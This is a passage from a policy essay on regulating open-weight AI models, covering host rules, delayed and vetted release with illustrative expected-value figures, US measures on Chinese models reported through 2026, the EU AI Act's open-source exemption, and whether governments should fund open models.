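A more practical reply is that large models need expensive hardware, so a government can regulate the companies that rent it out. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if governments apply them at the right points. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

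Rules for hosts would probably catch careless criminals. They would not cover small models that run on a laptop or hosts in countries without such rules. They would also reduce the privacy that leads honest customers to choose open models.

### Equal benefits for rivals and criminals

One argument against open release is that a published model is as useful to a foreign army or a criminal gang as to a school, so a government that wants to stay ahead of the army and stop the gang should not let developers give the model away. This applies mainly to a developer with the world's most capable model. For now, American companies such as Cursor's maker are building on Chinese models, so the United States gains a good deal from China's open releases.

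The argument does little to support banning American companies from using Chinese models. As Amodei pointed out, criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attacks. Just Security similarly argued that export controls on open models would be porous and could disrupt innovation. Amodei worries more about an authoritarian government having the most powerful models, and he thinks it is irrelevant whether those models are open, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army.

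A ban on Chinese models inside government is easier to defend than one that also covers private firms. Agencies hold data that foreign states want, and private firms bear no cost when an agency buys a more expensive model instead.

### What each side stands to gain

NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run open models. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on NVIDIA's chips, so users of open models could become NVIDIA's main customers. Replit pays for the models behind its product, so it gains from lower prices. OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models, but it may worry that the government will decide which models companies can offer.

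Anthropic would gain from restrictions on cheaper rivals. Compulsory tests would also cost it less, relative to income, than a small competitor, though the proposals Amodei praised would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya thinks Anthropic's security concerns are credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

These interests help explain who signed, but an argument can be sound even if its proponent profits from it. The interests matter more when outsiders cannot check a company's claims, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is. Some of the statements also go against the speaker's interest. Anthropic opposed a ban that would have removed some of its competitors, and Google and OpenAI praised products that undercut their own, although both companies also publish open-weight models.

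### Delay, vetted users and thresholds

A developer can delay release to test the model and warn the people who maintain important software, instead of publishing immediately or never publishing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a release brings 100 in benefits, and that there is a chance p that the model is dangerous and causes 3,000 in harm. Waiting six months for tests reduces the benefit to 80. The tests catch 80% of dangerous models, which the developer then withholds, and never reject a safe one. The expected results are

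release now: 100 − 3,000p

test first: 80(1 − 0.8p) − 600p = 80 − 664p

If p is 5%, releasing now gives −50 and testing first gives 46.8. If p is 0.5%, releasing now gives 85 and testing first gives about 77. Testing first is better when p is above roughly 0.9%, so a delay makes sense for a model near the frontier but not for every small one.

Another option is to give only vetted users access, which is safer if they use the model through the developer's service than if they receive the weights. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 100 organisations, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and one leak is enough to make the weights public. But users of a service don't get the control that makes open weights attractive, and someone must decide who qualifies. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not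 publish its list of "trusted partners" with early access to the most powerful models, which gives small companies good reason to worry about being left out.

A third approach would allow open release below a certain level of capability. Amodei's testing proposal works roughly this way, and Just Security recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, a legal term that usually means protection from liability for anyone who meets stated conditions.

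A threshold based on what other models can already do would rise with every release, letting small increases in risk add up. A fixed threshold avoids this, but it could block models that are no more dangerous than ones people downloaded years earlier. The test also has to include attempts to retrain the model, because users will try this. The test would have to apply in China too, as Amodei acknowledges. He thinks some cooperation is possible, since China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

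### What Washington had decided by December 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asked for a way to test frontier models before release. According to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026), the order made the arrangement voluntary and ruled out compulsory licences. On 4 August, officials showed companies the resulting framework, which gives the government up to 30 days to review a model.

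The framework covered only closed models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the text explicitly does not restrict open models after release. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The White House still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

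Exempting open models from review before release looks backwards on safety grounds. Review is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot correct an open model's mistakes after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that a voluntary framework was never suited to Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That is a good reason to exempt Chinese models but not American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared Chinese competition less than it feared a few closed companies dominating AI, which would explain the exemption better.

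Washington has also considered measures against Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals to keep Chinese models out of government. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) covers a bill to promote American alternatives. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports new rules on chips in other countries' data centres.

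| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| White House testing framework | Voluntary review of closed frontier models | Finalised in August, with open models exempt |
| Bill on American open models | Promote their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Advanced in Congress by early September |
| China FIREWALL Act | Stop federal agencies using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
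| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Stop the Defense Department using models from listed Chinese companies, or models derived from them | A proposal in October |
| Remote-access rule | Make overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries identify their end users | In force since 16 November |
| Disclosure rule | Make American companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

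None of these would stop an American from downloading Kimi K3 at home, and no general ban appears to have followed by early December. The rules on derived models could still affect many American firms, because a company that built its product on Qwen might have to rebuild it before selling to the government. The government has a similar problem, because one of its websites had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne.

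Political pressure increased at the end of the year. Jensen Huang, who had promoted the July letter, resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, and AsiaOne reported renewed calls for a tougher policy on China. A software trade group, by contrast, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

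### The EU's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It exempts developers who use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. A licence that limits who may use the model does not qualify. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

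The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer.

Computation is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a rough guide to it. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is

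6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection AI released in October, uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time. By this estimate, it would cross the threshold only after training on about 72 trillion tokens. A developer that trains efficiently can therefore produce a capable model and keep the exemption, unless the Commission intervenes. Even so, the EU's approach is more sensible than the American framework's, because it gives open developers less paperwork without ignoring the most capable models.

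### Permitting a release and paying for one

Someone can consistently support the right to publish a model and oppose spending public money on it. Let V be the benefit of the published model to users and H the expected harm, both compared with what would have happened without it. If a company has already paid for the training, a government should allow the release when

V − H > 0

For a grant, the cost C matters too, as do the chance *a* that the model would not exist without the grant and the extra cost of taxation *t*. Using the earlier formula, the grant is worthwhile when

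a(V − H − C) − tC > 0

Suppose V is 150, H is 40, C is 100 and *t* is 0.3. The release does 110 more good than harm, so the government should allow it. A grant would lose 20 even if the model could not exist without it, because the cost and the tax come to 130, more than the 110 gained.

A funder also can't rely on the marginal-risk argument as easily as a company can. If a new model adds no danger because equally capable ones are already free, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason. The exceptions are models that offer something other than greater capability. The Allen Institute's published training data, for example, helps scientists without giving hackers much new help.

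In the United States, a ban on publishing model weights would face a constitutional challenge because courts have treated computer code as protected speech, though it is unclear whether this protection covers weights. A government that pays for a model can much more easily set safety conditions in the contract.

Hedlin proposes that the US government promise money to any American developer whose open-weight model meets set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Hedlin thinks this prize would need tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would be about 66 times the budget of OMAI, which the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA are funding.

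Hedlin points out that some open-weight developers have had trouble raising money. But NVIDIA has already invested about $800 million in Reflection, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou, and Amazon published its Ergo model on 1 December without a prize. How much Hedlin's prize would add therefore depends on the standards the government sets. If it required safeguards that survive retraining, it could pay for something companies have little reason to develop themselves, but if it required only high test scores, it would mostly reward companies for models they were going to publish anyway.
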